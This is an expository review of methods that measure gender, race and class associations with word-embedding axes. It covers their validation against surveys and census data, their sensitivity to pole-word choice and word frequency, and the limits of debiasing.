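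Grand and colleagues asked whether one embedding can rank the same things differently on different features. Dolphins and alligators, for example, are similar in size but not in how dangerous they are. Projection onto a size axis and a danger axis recovered many such differences in human ratings. This is harder than separating *Jamal* from *Connor*, because general similarity between words can't produce two different rankings of the same animals. But projection failed for some combinations of category and feature. Erk and Apidianaki, using the same ratings, reported some results that were no better than guessing, such as the one for the speed of sports. An analyst couldn't have spotted these failures without the human ratings.

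*Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a 2022 review, describes a study in which Kurdi and colleagues used an embedding built from 600 billion words of online text to score 20 social groups, such as professionals, Muslims and the unemployed, on warmth and competence. The two rose together in both the embedding and the Implicit Association Test, although psychologists expect a trade-off between them in stereotypes. The review takes this as a sign that embeddings capture implicit associations, but the agreement could also mean that both methods partly measure how much people like a group.

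### How much of a word's vector is gender?

An axis can match human ratings well and still capture only a tiny part of the differences between words. In the Google News embedding, Kozlowski and colleagues found that the gender axis accounts for 0.57% of the total variance among word vectors, the race axis for 0.48% and the class axis for 0.47%.

In a 300-dimensional space, the average direction accounts for 1/300 of the variance, or 0.33%. The gender axis accounts for about 1.7 times that share, and the other two axes for about 1.4 times. The largest share for any direction is only 3.65%.

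An axis that explains a larger share of variance also isn't necessarily more important socially. Early in the project, the researchers looked for the most important axis by computing the variance explained by every pair of antonyms in WordNet, and steroidal–nonsteroidal explained the most. They report this in a footnote to the published article as a warning against choosing axes without a theory.

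They also measured how much their historical results depend on which books are in the collection. They divided the text into 20 separate parts, trained an embedding on each, and calculated the same score or angle from each embedding. The variation among the 20 results gives a 90% confidence interval. Each part holds only a twentieth of the text, so its results are noisier than those from the whole collection. To correct for this, they divided the deviations by √20, or about 4.5. For example, if one part differs from the average by 0.02, that counts as about 0.0045 for the full collection.

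The resulting intervals can be very narrow. In American books from 1890 to 1910, the gender axis had a cosine of 0.219 with the rugged–delicate axis, with an interval from 0.213 to 0.224. Words that are rare or appear in very different contexts get wider intervals. The intervals help guard against reading meaning into noise, but they only cover uncertainty from the choice of texts. If *black* and *white* mostly refer to colours rather than race, all 20 embeddings will have the same error, and the interval will be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

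### Women's share of occupations

Garg and colleagues compared their scores with a social fact, the percentage of women in each occupation. For Google News vectors and occupation figures from 2015, r² was 0.499, which means that the scores and the percentages share half of their variation. The correlation itself is the square root, 0.71. (The 2022 review gives the correlation as 0.50, apparently by confusing the two.)

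The table lists this result with the team's other comparisons. The two rows marked with an asterisk come from the 2017 preprint, which used the logarithm of the ratio of women to men instead of percentages.

| Scores compared with | r² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of occupations, Google News | 0.499 | 0.71 |
| The same, Common Crawl* | 0.127 | 0.36 |
| The same, Wikipedia and newswire* | 0.085 | 0.29 |
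| Hispanic share of occupations, Google News | 0.279 | 0.53 |
| Asian share of occupations, Google News | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| Gender ratings of 230 adjectives, 1977 and 1990 | at least 0.095 | at least 0.31 |
| Students' stereotypes of Chinese people, 1933–1969 | 0.146 | 0.38 |

Every result in the table is statistically significant, and Garg and colleagues treat them all as validation, but the results vary in strength. The result for women's occupations in Google News is strong, but in the two other modern embeddings the scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in the occupation figures. The choice of embedding matters far more here than in Kozlowski's survey, where GloVe vectors from Common Crawl matched gender ratings slightly better than Google News did.

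For adjectives, Garg and colleagues compared the scores with surveys in which people had judged how strongly words such as *headstrong*, *fickle* and *talkative* suggest a man or a woman. The scores share roughly a tenth of their variation with those judgments, a match that Garg and colleagues acknowledge is noisy. It is good enough to detect an average difference between large groups of adjectives, but not to trust any single adjective's score.

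The ethnic comparisons used 20 surnames for each group as pole words. The method couldn't cover Black Americans, because their most common surnames largely overlap with those of white Americans. The result for Asian Americans was only just significant (p = 0.041), although *professor*, *physicist* and *scientist* were among the occupations most associated with Asian surnames. The ten highest scores can fit a stereotype well even when the scores as a whole predict very little.

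### Beliefs or facts?

Gender scores match people's beliefs about occupations better than they match the workforce. For 44 occupations, Garg and colleagues had both census figures and the crowd ratings of stereotypes that Bolukbasi's team had collected. The scores had an r² of 0.655 with the ratings and 0.452 with the census figures.

They then predicted both the scores and the ratings from the census figures. The errors in the two sets of predictions had a correlation of 0.81. When the crowd rated an occupation as more female than the census figures predicted, its embedding score was usually more female than predicted too. In the preprint, Garg and colleagues also predicted the scores from the crowd ratings and census figures together. The ratings remained a significant predictor, while the census figures added nothing detectable.

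This comparison somewhat favours the crowd, because the crowd rated the very words that the embedding contains. Census categories don't correspond so neatly to single words, so the researchers matched them by hand, counting both chemical and electrical engineers as *engineer* and counting chemists under both *chemist* and *scientist*. Such mismatches weaken the link with the census, but they are unlikely to explain the leftovers, since they give no obvious reason for the crowd and the embedding to depart from the census in the same direction.

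The r² of 0.655 corresponds to a correlation of 0.81, well above the 0.51 that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported for ratings from the same project and the same Google News vectors. Garg's team used about 20 pole words for each gender instead of one pronoun, a shorter list of mostly familiar occupations, and a different type of correlation, any of which could have raised the figure. Each correlation measures agreement between embeddings and people only for the words used to compute it.

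For some words, axis scores match what people believe but not the facts. African American artists in Detroit helped to create techno in the 1980s, but Kozlowski's survey respondents rated it as fairly white, and the Google News axis places it there too. In American books, *journalist* moved from the masculine to the feminine side during the twentieth century, although most journalists were still men at the end of the century. The respondents also rated the word as slightly feminine. Kozlowski and colleagues mention that the media increasingly catered to female consumers at the time, which may explain the shift.

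A whole axis can depart from the facts in this way. Throughout the century, American books associated wealth with femininity, even though men earned and owned more. The ten nouns with the highest affluence scores in the 1900s included *fragrance*, *perfume*, *jewels* and *gems*, all strongly feminine. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that wealthy families displayed their money through the women's clothes and jewellery. In sociology journals, which increasingly covered unequal pay and property, wealth was associated with masculinity in the second half of the century. The two sets of texts described the same society but gave opposite signs, so interpreting a score requires knowing what kind of text it came from.

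Comparisons between countries raise the same issue. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* (2023) used the WEAT on 82 language editions of Wikipedia and 75 languages from Common Crawl to measure how strongly text links men with careers, mathematics and science. These links were stronger in richer countries, which tend to have smaller gaps between women and men in schooling and legal rights. This is not what one would expect if text simply mirrored women's position. But the researchers translated their word lists from English, and a list that suits some languages less well could make associations in those languages look weaker than they are.

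### Change over a century

These scores would be most valuable for measuring past beliefs, because historians can't survey people who have died. Garg and colleagues used nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, and compared occupation scores with census figures from the same period. The fit was weaker than in the Google News embedding. In the preprint, r² ranged from 0.107 for the 1990s to 0.301 for the 1920s, and in the published version it was at least 0.123 in every decade.

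They argue that a given score corresponds to roughly the same percentage of women in any decade. A single line fitted to all decades had an r² of 0.236, and giving each decade its own intercept raised this only to 0.298. But in the preprint's separate fits for each decade, the slope was 47 for the 1910s and 22 for the 1990s, so the same difference in score went with more than twice as large a difference in the log ratio of women to men in the earlier decade. Both slopes are imprecise, with standard errors of about 10 and 8, so the true change could be much smaller, but the data don't establish that the scale stayed fixed.

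The zero point also differed from that in Google News. In the historical embeddings, occupations with equal numbers of women and men lay closer to the men's words in every decade. Garg and colleagues describe this as an additional bias against women, and it may be, but their distance formula can also shift the zero point.

Averaged over all occupations, the scores moved towards women from the 1950s to the 1990s, and women's share of the workforce rose. This is weak evidence by itself, because two averages that both rise over a few decades will always look closely related. The evidence would be stronger if the occupations whose share of women changed most also had the largest changes in score.

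Garg and colleagues tested whether changes in the scores matched changes in stereotypes of Chinese people. In 1933 and 1969, Princeton students had reported their stereotypes of ethnic groups by choosing from words such as *industrious* and *superstitious*. Changes in the students' answers correlated with changes in the scores with an r² of 0.472, compared with 0.146 for the levels of the answers and scores. This is the most direct evidence that the scores can follow changing beliefs, but the reported statistics imply that the test used only about a dozen adjectives, and Princeton undergraduates were not typical Americans.

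Other historical findings have not been checked this way. Adjectives for competence, such as *intelligent* and *logical*, moved towards women by 0.005 per decade between 1960 and 1990. Garg and colleagues calculated that at this rate the words would become neutral shortly after 2020. That calculation extends a small trend by three decades, and the scores it uses share only about a tenth of their variation with people's ratings of adjectives.

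Kozlowski and colleagues had stronger evidence for their result about education and wealth. For each decade, they measured the angle between two axes to see how far a culture treats the two distinctions as the same. In the 1900s, the affluence axis was only weakly linked to education and more strongly linked to cultivation, meaning refinement and good manners. By the 1990s, education had the strongest link to affluence of the six axes they compared with it.

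They then used the 50,000 most common words of each decade to predict affluence scores from education and cultivation scores together. In the first half of the century, when two words had the same cultivation score, the one with the higher education score tended to have a slightly lower affluence score. By the 1990s, it tended to have a much higher affluence score.

In census data, the correlation between an occupation's average income and its workers' average years of schooling rose sharply between 1950 and 2000. The link between the education and affluence scores of occupation names also began to rise in the 1950s. This is again only a match between two rising trends, but a general drift in the language or in the mix of books should also have changed the other angles between the axes, and most of those hardly changed over the century.

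## How much does the score depend on the pole words?

When each pole has only one word, the choice of words can decide whether an occupation scores as female or male. Averaging many words makes an axis more stable, but it can't correct a mistake that all the words share.

When An and colleagues designed SemAxis, they tested how much the choice of pole words matters for sentiment. They took ten positive and ten negative words and built an axis from each of the 100 positive–negative pairs. The average AUC was 78.2, where guessing gives 50. The best pair, good–bad, scored 92.4, and the worst, happy–evil, scored 67.2.

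Few analysts would choose most of these pairs. *Happy* describes mood and *evil* describes character, so they differ in more than sentiment. The test therefore overstates the risk for someone who picks true opposites. But An and colleagues could identify good–bad as the best pair only because they had a lexicon with the right answers, and most social axes have no such lexicon.

The axis built from all twenty words is the average of the 100 single-pair axes. Its AUC was 92.2, 14 points above the average AUC for single pairs, so the errors of the individual pairs must largely cancel out.

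Adding the ten nearest neighbours of each pole word helped much less, raising the average from 78.2 to 80.6 and the minimum to just over 71. The neighbours of *happy* are probably other words for moods, which repeat its peculiarities instead of balancing them. A word's neighbours can also include its opposite. In the Google News vectors, *man* and *woman* are each other's nearest neighbours, as Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) report in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*. Expanding man–woman by the SemAxis recipe would put both words in both poles, and the subtraction would cancel them, leaving only the other neighbours to define the axis.

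Results also varied between published word lists. When An and colleagues took the most positive and most negative words from two established sentiment lexicons, the AUC was 77.8 with one and 67.5 with the other.

### She and he, or woman and man?

Zhang and colleagues took the ten gender pairs that Bolukbasi's team had used and scored 320 professions on each pair separately, in the same Google News vectors. They measured how well the pairs agreed on whether a profession leaned female or male using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. For the association difference, kappa was 0.45. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way on all ten pairs.

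The choice of word pair affected the score more than the choice of formula. Zhang and colleagues also tried RIPA, a measure from Ethayarajh's team that divides by the length of the axis but leaves the word vectors at their original lengths. When both measures used the same pair, RIPA and the association difference agreed on the direction of bias with an average kappa of 0.83. But when the pair changed from she–he to woman–man, *surgeon* moved from the male side to the female side under RIPA.

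Even capitalizing the pole words changed the results. The axes she–he and She–He agreed with a kappa of 0.65, but for gal–guy and Gal–Guy the kappa was only 0.03, perhaps because *Guy* is also a first name. The form of the scored word also matters, since *surgeon* leaned male on she–he while *surgeons* leaned female.

The researchers next compared the axes with a 1974 psychological questionnaire that lists traits considered desirable in women, such as being compassionate, and in men, such as being assertive. Kappa was 0.45 for mother–father, 0.35 for she–he, 0.07 for woman–man and −0.08 for girl–boy. An analyst who chose *woman* and *man* would have found almost no sign of these stereotypes. The low figures aren't necessarily errors, because newspapers may not reflect ideals from the 1970s. A test on animal names, such as *hen* and *rooster*, has clearer answers. She–he had a kappa of 0.54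 on this test, while female–male had only 0.08, even though it seems the most literal gender axis.

Counting changes of direction can overstate the problem, because a word that moves from 0.01 to −0.01 counts as a reversal. But the changes were often large. On average, 69% of switches between word pairs moved a profession's association difference by more than 0.053, the standard deviation of scores in the general vocabulary. Some of this movement could be all the professions shifting together, which would change their signs but not their order. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how well the rankings agreed, so their results are stronger evidence against trusting the sign of a score than against trusting a ranking.

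### How much averaging helps

The difference vectors of the ten gender pairs had an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, or an angle of 60 degrees. This is high for word vectors, since differences between random words have an average cosine of 0. But two axes 60 degrees apart would still give opposite signs to a third of words (60/180) if words pointed evenly in all directions. The observed kappa of 0.45 corresponds to disagreement on slightly more than a quarter of professions, if each pair divides them about evenly.

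The same reasoning shows what averaging can achieve. Suppose that pair differences, rescaled to length 1, have an average cosine of c with one another. If two analysts each average n different pairs of this kind, the cosine between their axes will be about

nc / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Psychologists use this formula, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions.

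| Average cosine between pairs | Pairs in each axis | Cosine between the two axes | Words with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.91 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.53 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.82 | 20% |

An axis built from ten word pairs would be fairly stable if the pairs were as parallel as those for gender. If the pairs for another concept had an average cosine of only 0.1, an axis built from ten of them would be about as unreliable as one built from a single gender pair.

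These figures are optimistic because they assume that every pair adds new information, which the three pronoun pairs hardly do. Averaging also doesn't change which concept the words have in common. Joseph and Morgan varied the pole words, among other things, and found that accuracy depends more on which belief is measured than on how it is measured.

### What is in the published lists

Researchers often take their pole words from earlier papers. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused sets from earlier research on bias, seven extracted words from the text under study, six borrowed from the social sciences and five used words the researchers chose themselves. Some papers used more than one of these methods. Many didn't explain their choices, and for one paper Antoniak and Mimno couldn't find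 the full list.

Some sets include words that already carry the association they are meant to help measure. A list for domestic work includes *mom* and *mum*, so it will be associated with women whatever the text says about housework. The unpleasant words that Caliskan's team took from psychology include *jail*, *poverty* and *cancer*. A group that newspapers often mention in reports on poverty will score as unpleasant even if the reports are sympathetic.

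Garg's team compiled lists of twenty surnames each for Black and white Americans, and nineteen of the names are on both lists. When the average of one list is subtracted from the average of the other, the shared names cancel, so the axis is only one twentieth of the difference between *Howard* and *Nelson*. Garg's team left Black Americans out for this reason, but a later researcher who copied the lists without checking would still get a score for every word.

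Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of list matters by measuring how similar six published sets of "female" words were to the average of the unpleasant words. They used two embeddings, one trained on reviews of romance novels and one on reviews of history books and biographies. The six sets gave consistent results for romance but very different ones for history and biography. A scholar asking which genre's reviewers portray women more negatively could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the set.

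Some of this variation reflects real differences between the word sets. One of the six sets contains stereotypically female jobs, such as nanny and hairdresser, and another contains roles such as nun, heroine and widow. Reviewers may well write about widows in sadder contexts than about women in general. The test also used only female words. Subtracting a matching male set would remove anything that affects both sexes equally, so full axis scores might vary less.

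### Checking the poles against each other

Antoniak and Mimno proposed a check called coherence. It ranks the whole vocabulary along the axis and scores how far apart the two sets of pole words lie in the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an embedding of Wikipedia articles, a set of family words and pronouns (*sister*, *mother*, *she* against *brother*, *father*, *he*) scored 0.909. A much longer list of gendered words, which includes *countrywoman*, *sororal* and *witches*, scored 0.375. The nearly identical surname lists scored 0.050.

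A high coherence proves little, because the pole words help to define the axis on which the check then places them, although a low coherence is still a clear warning. Suppose each pole has five words and the vectors of all ten are at right angles to one another, so the words are unrelated. Each pole word then has a cosine of 0.32 or −0.32 with the axis. In the 100-dimensional embeddings that Antoniak and Mimno used, a random word would typically lie within about 0.1 of zero, so the ten unrelated words would look very well separated. Their artificial sets behaved this way. Units of length, such as *mile* and *yard*, scored 1.000 after rounding against a set containing *example*, *purposes* and *shorthand*, although the two sets are not meaningful opposites.

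Erk and Apidianaki describe a stricter check by Lucy and colleagues (2022). It leaves out one pole word at a time, builds the axis from the rest, and tests whether the omitted word falls nearer to its own pole. Ten unrelated words should fail this test about half the time.

Antoniak and Mimno also found that similar poles make weaker axes. In artificial sets of nouns from the Wikipedia embedding, the cosine between the averages of the two poles had a correlation of −0.67 with the share of variation explained by the first principal component. Among published sets, lists of Black and white first names were more alike than lists of roles such as *slave* and *criminal* against *manager* and *executive*, and their first component explained less variation. The roles are easier to separate because they differ in status and respectability, which is the stereotype itself, so this doesn't make them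 a better choice.

How the words are paired affects principal components but not simple averages. In an embedding of *New York Times* articles, the ten original gender pairs produced one component that explained much more variation than the others. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairings, no component stood out in this way. In one shuffled version, *son*, *father*, *mother* and *aunt* all appeared at the same end, so the axis had more to do with family than with gender. For social class, though, shuffled pairs produced a component that explained more variation than the one from the original pairs, such as *richest*–*poorest*. A component can therefore explain a large share of the variation without measuring the intended concept.

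In *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues rebuilt the experiments from the original paper and correspondence with Antoniak, because the code wasn't public. They confirmed that the published female sets give inconsistent results, that shuffling the gender pairs damages the principal component, and that coherence is lower for similar poles in all four collections of text.

Van der Togt and colleagues found the link between similarity and explained variation only in the Wikipedia and *New York Times* embeddings. In the two collections of book reviews it was almost absent or slightly reversed, although Antoniak and Mimno had reported similar trends in their other collections. Van der Togt and colleagues also counted 228,318 different words in the Wikipedia text, where the original paper gives 546,828, and the official figure is much closer to their count. The main claim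 doesn't depend on either point. Because they used the same word sets and texts, their work confirms the original measurements but doesn't test whether the results extend to other material.

### Opposites are close together

People use opposites in similar contexts (water can be hot or cold, and a patient can be a man or a woman), so the word vectors for opposites are similar. In the Google News vectors, Zhang and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between *man* and *woman* and 0.61 between *she* and *he*, compared with an average of 0.13 for random pairs.

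Subtraction removes what the two pole words share, but the difference vector is short, so each word's peculiarities affect its direction more. Suppose that irrelevant uses, such as *man* as an exclamation, shift each pole word's vector by 0.3 in a random direction. The two shifts would add an error of about 0.42 to the difference. That error would turn a she–he axis, which is 0.88 long, by about 26 degrees, and a woman–man axis, which is 0.68 long, by about 32 degrees.

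Choosing words that are further apart makes the axis longer, but usually by adding differences unrelated to the concept, as with *happy* and *evil*. Averaging many pairs of close opposites that differ in only one respect works better. With models that compute a new vector for each sentence, an analyst can also select sentences in which the opposite word wouldn't fit, as Lucy and colleagues did.

### When zero isn't neutral

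Analysts usually assume that a word unrelated to either pole will score about zero. Ohamadike, Durrheim and Primus (2026) tested this assumption for race in *Whose Centre Holds?* (*Social Science Computer Review*). They built axes from African and European names and scored 180 everyday words that raters considered racially neutral. However, the five raters agreed with one another no better than chance.

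On the axis that combined all the names, the everyday words leaned towards the European end in all three embeddings. Their average score was −0.31 in Wiki-News, which comes from Wikipedia, news and other web text, and −0.04 in both Google News and South African news. In Wiki-News, at least 99% of the words fell on the European side. The words leaned the same way in all 1,000 repetitions, each using a random 80% of the names.

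Ohamadike and colleagues interpret this as evidence that whiteness is the unstated norm in these texts. Writers tend to mention race when a person isn't white, so everyday words end up closer to the white pole. The shift is well supported, but this explanation is less certain. Any two groups of names will produce a shift if one is closer to ordinary vocabulary than the other, and the researchers didn't test groups that differ in something other than race. They found that word frequency explains part of the effect. They also expected the shift to be strongest in the South African and American news, but it was strongest in the general collection.

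Whatever causes the shift, the sign of a score can be misleading. A word that scores −0.20 on the Wiki-News axis is on the European side of zero, but it leans less European than everyday words, which average −0.31. Subtracting that average gives +0.11, on the African side. Comparisons between words on the same axis, including the WEAT, don't need this correction because the shift cancels out.

One pole can also influence the scores more than the other. If similarity to African names varies widely from word to word and similarity to European names hardly varies, the scores mostly reflect how close each word is to African names. Ohamadike and colleagues found this in Google News and the reverse in South African news. In Wiki-News, the African names dominated in only 59% of repetitions, so the evidence for an imbalance there is weak. A researcher can detect this imbalance by reporting the similarity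 to each pole alongside the difference.

### Choosing pairs that point the same way

Boutyline and Johnston looked for a way to recognise good pole words from the vectors alone, in *Forging Better Axes* (2023). They recommend a measure called PairDir, which shows how nearly parallel the differences between paired words are. Their finding, quoted in R Documentation's *test_anchors {text2map}* page, is that PairDir "consistently outperforms other reliability metrics in explaining axis accuracy". Fournier and colleagues had earlier defined a score of the same kind for analogies:

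[1 / (N(N − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ oᵢ · oⱼ

Here N is the number of word pairs and oᵢ is the difference vector of pair i, rescaled to length 1. The score is the average cosine between these vectors, which is the c in the formula for averaging. Such a measure should predict accuracy because, when c is high, a few pairs are enough to fix the direction of the axis, and another analyst's pairs should give nearly the same axis.

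The text2map software normally checks only the pairs that the analyst specifies, but it can also use every combination of a word from one pole with a word from the other. Scores from the two settings may not be comparable, because combinations that share a word, such as big–small and big–little, will have similar differences whatever the other words mean. With three completely unrelated words at each pole, the differences from all nine combinations would have an average cosine of 0.25, compared with 0 for three separate pairs.

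Near-copies such as rich–poor and richer–poorer can raise the score in the same way. PairDir also doesn't show what the pairs have in common. If the Black and white names in every pair also differ in social class, the differences can be highly parallel and still mix race with class.

*Anchoring race*, a study in the *Journal of Computational Social Science*, used metrics to choose pole words and checked the results against human ratings. Names from sub-Saharan Africa and Europe gave more stable axes than the other categories, and positions on those axes matched people's ratings best. American names generalised less well to other embeddings. But the contrast between African and European names differs from the one between Black and white Americans, so a researcher who switches to the more stable names may also change what the axis measures.

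### Adding human ratings

Erk and Apidianaki improve the axis by combining pole words with people's ratings. For danger, people might rate a dolphin 2.1 and a tiger 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. They fit a direction f so that each rated word's dot product with f is close to a linear function of its rating. They also assign extreme ratings to the pole words and penalise f for pointing away from the ordinary axis.

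The pole words help the program find a direction that also works for words it hasn't seen. The ratings alone aren't enough for this. Most of the test categories had about 50 words, while a GloVe vector has 300 numbers, so many directions fit all the ratings perfectly. The program found a perfect fit even when the researchers assigned the ratings to the wrong words.

With GloVe, the combined method put 80% of word pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 64% for pole words alone. It did better on all 50 tested combinations of category and property. The gains averaged 27.3 percentage points in the 20% of cases where pole words alone did worst, but only 1.7 points in the 20% where they did best. Accuracy for the speed of sports rose from 46% to 78%, while accuracy for the gender of first names stayed at 87%.

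Part of this gain probably comes from the researchers comparing each new word not only with other new words but also with words whose ratings the program had already used. A program that had learned the order of the rated words perfectly, but had no information about the new ones and placed them all in the middle, would get 75% of the comparisons between new and rated words right. With 40 rated and 10 new words, its overall accuracy would be about 72%, so 80% is less impressive than it looks. The ordinary axis doesn't use the ratings, so its score isn't raised in this way.

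The errors follow a similar pattern. The researchers standardised the ratings, so giving every word the average rating would produce a mean squared error of about 1. The combined method's typical error was 0.7 with GloVe, a modest improvement, and about 2 with BERT and RoBERTa vectors, which is worse than using the average. With GloVe, the combined method was slightly less accurate than pole words alone on two larger sets of more than 1,000 words, rated for complexity and formality.

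Erk and Apidianaki acknowledge that ratings also raise a problem for research on bias, because the people who supply them may hold the biases under study. A researcher who fits a gender axis to people's stereotypes of occupations can't use the positions of those occupations as evidence that the text contains the same stereotypes. Less contentious ratings, such as whether animal names refer to females or males, would avoid this circularity, but an axis fitted to words like "hen" and "rooster" may not be the right one for words like "nurse" and "surgeon".

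## What else does an axis pick up, and what does it miss?

An axis score reflects every difference between the two sets of pole words, including how often they occur and which social class they suggest. It can miss associations that link words to each other without involving the pole words. Equally good embeddings of the same text can also give different scores.

### Frequent words and rare words

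A word's vector depends on how often the word occurs as well as on what it means. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa et al., 2022) showed this by shuffling all the words of Wikipedia and training word2vec, GloVe and fastText on the result. Each word kept its frequency but lost its contexts, so any two words should have been about equally similar, but frequent words had high cosines with one another. In all three embeddings, the two directions along which the vectors varied most also followed frequency closely. Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of training settings tested.

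A likely reason is that a very frequent word occurs beside words of every kind, so training pushes the vectors of all frequent words in similar directions. A rare word gets few updates, from a handful of contexts, and its vector is noisier.

Word frequency affects gender scores because *he* occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and *she* only 3.5 million times. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, calculated the association difference for 222,144 words, using eight female and eight male pole words. Frequent words leaned male on average in both word2vec and GloVe, and rare words leaned female in GloVe. To test whether Wikipedia's content caused this pattern, they repeated the measurement on five shuffled versions of the text. Words with more than about 10,000 occurrences still leaned male. Shuffled text contains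 no stereotypes, so this lean must come from the method.

Valentini and colleagues call the lean large, but they measured it relative to the spread of the scores, which is probably small in shuffled text. The 2022 study better shows how much frequency can affect individual words. The researchers deleted random sentences containing *he* until only a million, 100,000 or 10,000 uses remained, leaving more than three million uses of *she*. The remaining sentences used *he* in the same mix of contexts, so its associations should not have changed. In GloVe, however, *war* and *battle* moved to the female side once *he* was rare enough, and scored as more female than *hostess*. Frequent words moved towards the more frequent pronoun and rare words towards the rarer one.

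In fastText, by contrast, words of every frequency moved towards *she*, which affects the sign of a score more than the ranking. In word2vec, only the scores of very frequent words changed much. Similar patterns appeared for *african* against *european* and for *rich* against *poor*.

The most extreme version of the experiment made *he* over 300 times rarer than *she*. That wouldn't happen in ordinary English text, so the result shows the direction of the error better than its usual size. Lists of names, however, can differ in frequency far more than pronouns do.

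One remedy is to count words directly. Valentini and colleagues recommend the score

log [ P(w near female words) / P(w near male words) ]

This is the calculation that Turney and Littman made with AltaVista in 2003. In shuffled text, its scores leaned slightly male at all word frequencies, with no clear trend. But it only registers words that occur near the pole words, so it can't use the indirect evidence that makes embeddings useful, and it is noisy for rare words.

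Someone who prefers an embedding can choose pole words with similar average frequencies, or duplicate documents until the two sets are balanced, though balancing every word in a long list is difficult. Retraining on shuffled text is a useful check, because any score that remains after shuffling is an artefact.

### Black names on Twitter

People use positive words more often than negative ones. Rare names can therefore end up near unpleasant words, whatever anyone writes about the people who have them. A study of American cities by van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, shows how this can mislead researchers.

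They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas. They trained a shared word2vec model and then continued training it on 500,000 tweets from one area at a time, much as An's team had done with Reddit forums. For each area, they used the WEAT to measure how much more closely Black names were associated with unpleasant words than white names were. They compared the results with five other measures of racial attitudes and conditions. The table shows the strength of each relationship, without and with controls for other factors.

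| WEAT score compared with | No controls | Poverty, education, population and region | Share of Black residents | Relative frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Self-reported bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.08 |

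The WEAT mostly measured how rare Black names were in an area's tweets, rather than racism. People tweet these names less often where fewer Black people live. In the first row, areas with higher WEAT scores had more implicit bias, and the usual controls hardly changed this relationship, but it almost vanished once the researchers took the frequency of Black names into account. The negative signs in the last three rows also cast doubt on the WEAT as a measure of racism, since they mean that areas with higher scores had less resentment and less segregation.

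The researchers conclude that name frequency explains all five relationships. None of the figures in the last column is statistically significant, but the segregation figure is no smaller than it is with the other controls. With only 214 areas, the study is also too small to rule out a weak but real link with self-reported bias. Still, it shows that a plausible correlation with an outside measure isn't enough to validate a score. Van Loon and colleagues advise measuring the frequency of the pole words and controlling for it.

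### When gender and class overlap

Two axes for different concepts can point in partly the same direction, so a word can score on one because of its association with the other. Suppose the gender axis (female minus male) and the class axis (rich minus poor) have a cosine of 0.3. If *yacht* scores 0.5 on the class axis and is connected with gender only through wealth, it will still score 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 on the gender axis. Overlaps of this size are realistic, since Kozlowski's gender axis had a cosine of 0.219 with the rugged–delicate axis in books from around 1900.

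To see how much of a gender score remains after allowing for class, an analyst can use

(g − r × c) / √(1 − r²)

where g and c are the word's scores on the gender and class axes, and r is the cosine between the axes. For *yacht* this gives (0.15 − 0.3 × 0.5) / 0.954 = 0. A word with the same gender score of 0.15 but a class score of −0.2 gets 0.22, so its link with women is stronger than the original score suggested.

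Whether to make this correction depends on where the overlap comes from. If the pole words include *lady* and *guy*, the gender axis will also pick up class, because *lady* sounds more refined. That is a flaw in the word list, and better pole words will reduce it. But if the text itself associates wealth with women, as twentieth-century American books did, the overlap is part of the culture under study, and removing it hides a finding. If the overlap persists on an axis made only from pronouns, the second explanation becomes more likely.

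Any correction also has to assign the shared part to one of the axes. For *yacht*, taking class first gives 0.5 for class and 0 for gender, while taking gender first gives 0.48 for class and 0.15 for gender. *The SAME Score* (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, 2024), whose method removes overlaps one axis at a time, warns users about this and advises them to check how the axes correlate. Reporting the cosine between the axes alongside the uncorrected scores lets readers make either correction themselves.

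### What remains after removing the gender direction

A word can have a strong association that its axis score doesn't show. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two embeddings whose makers had tried to remove gender. One was the word2vec embedding that Bolukbasi's team had neutralised and equalised. The other was GN-GloVe, trained to keep gender in a single coordinate.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most female and 500 most male words in the original vectors, leaving out words such as *mother* that are gendered by definition. They then clustered the debiased vectors of these words into two groups without using any information about gender. In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and had it predict the original bias of 4,000 others. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated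 this count with the word's original score.

| Test | Word2vec before | Word2vec after | GloVe before | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster matching their former bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Words classified correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between neighbours and original score | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows. The figures stay high because removing one direction leaves most similarities between words almost unchanged. *Nurse* no longer leans towards *she*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*.

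A score of zero on the gender axis therefore means only that a word is equally close to the explicitly female and male pole words, and the word may still be associated with gender. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association but "does not determine it". They suggest using the share of male-leaning or female-leaning neighbours as a second measure. An analyst can calculate this share for any word if they have an embedding with the original gender direction to label the neighbours.

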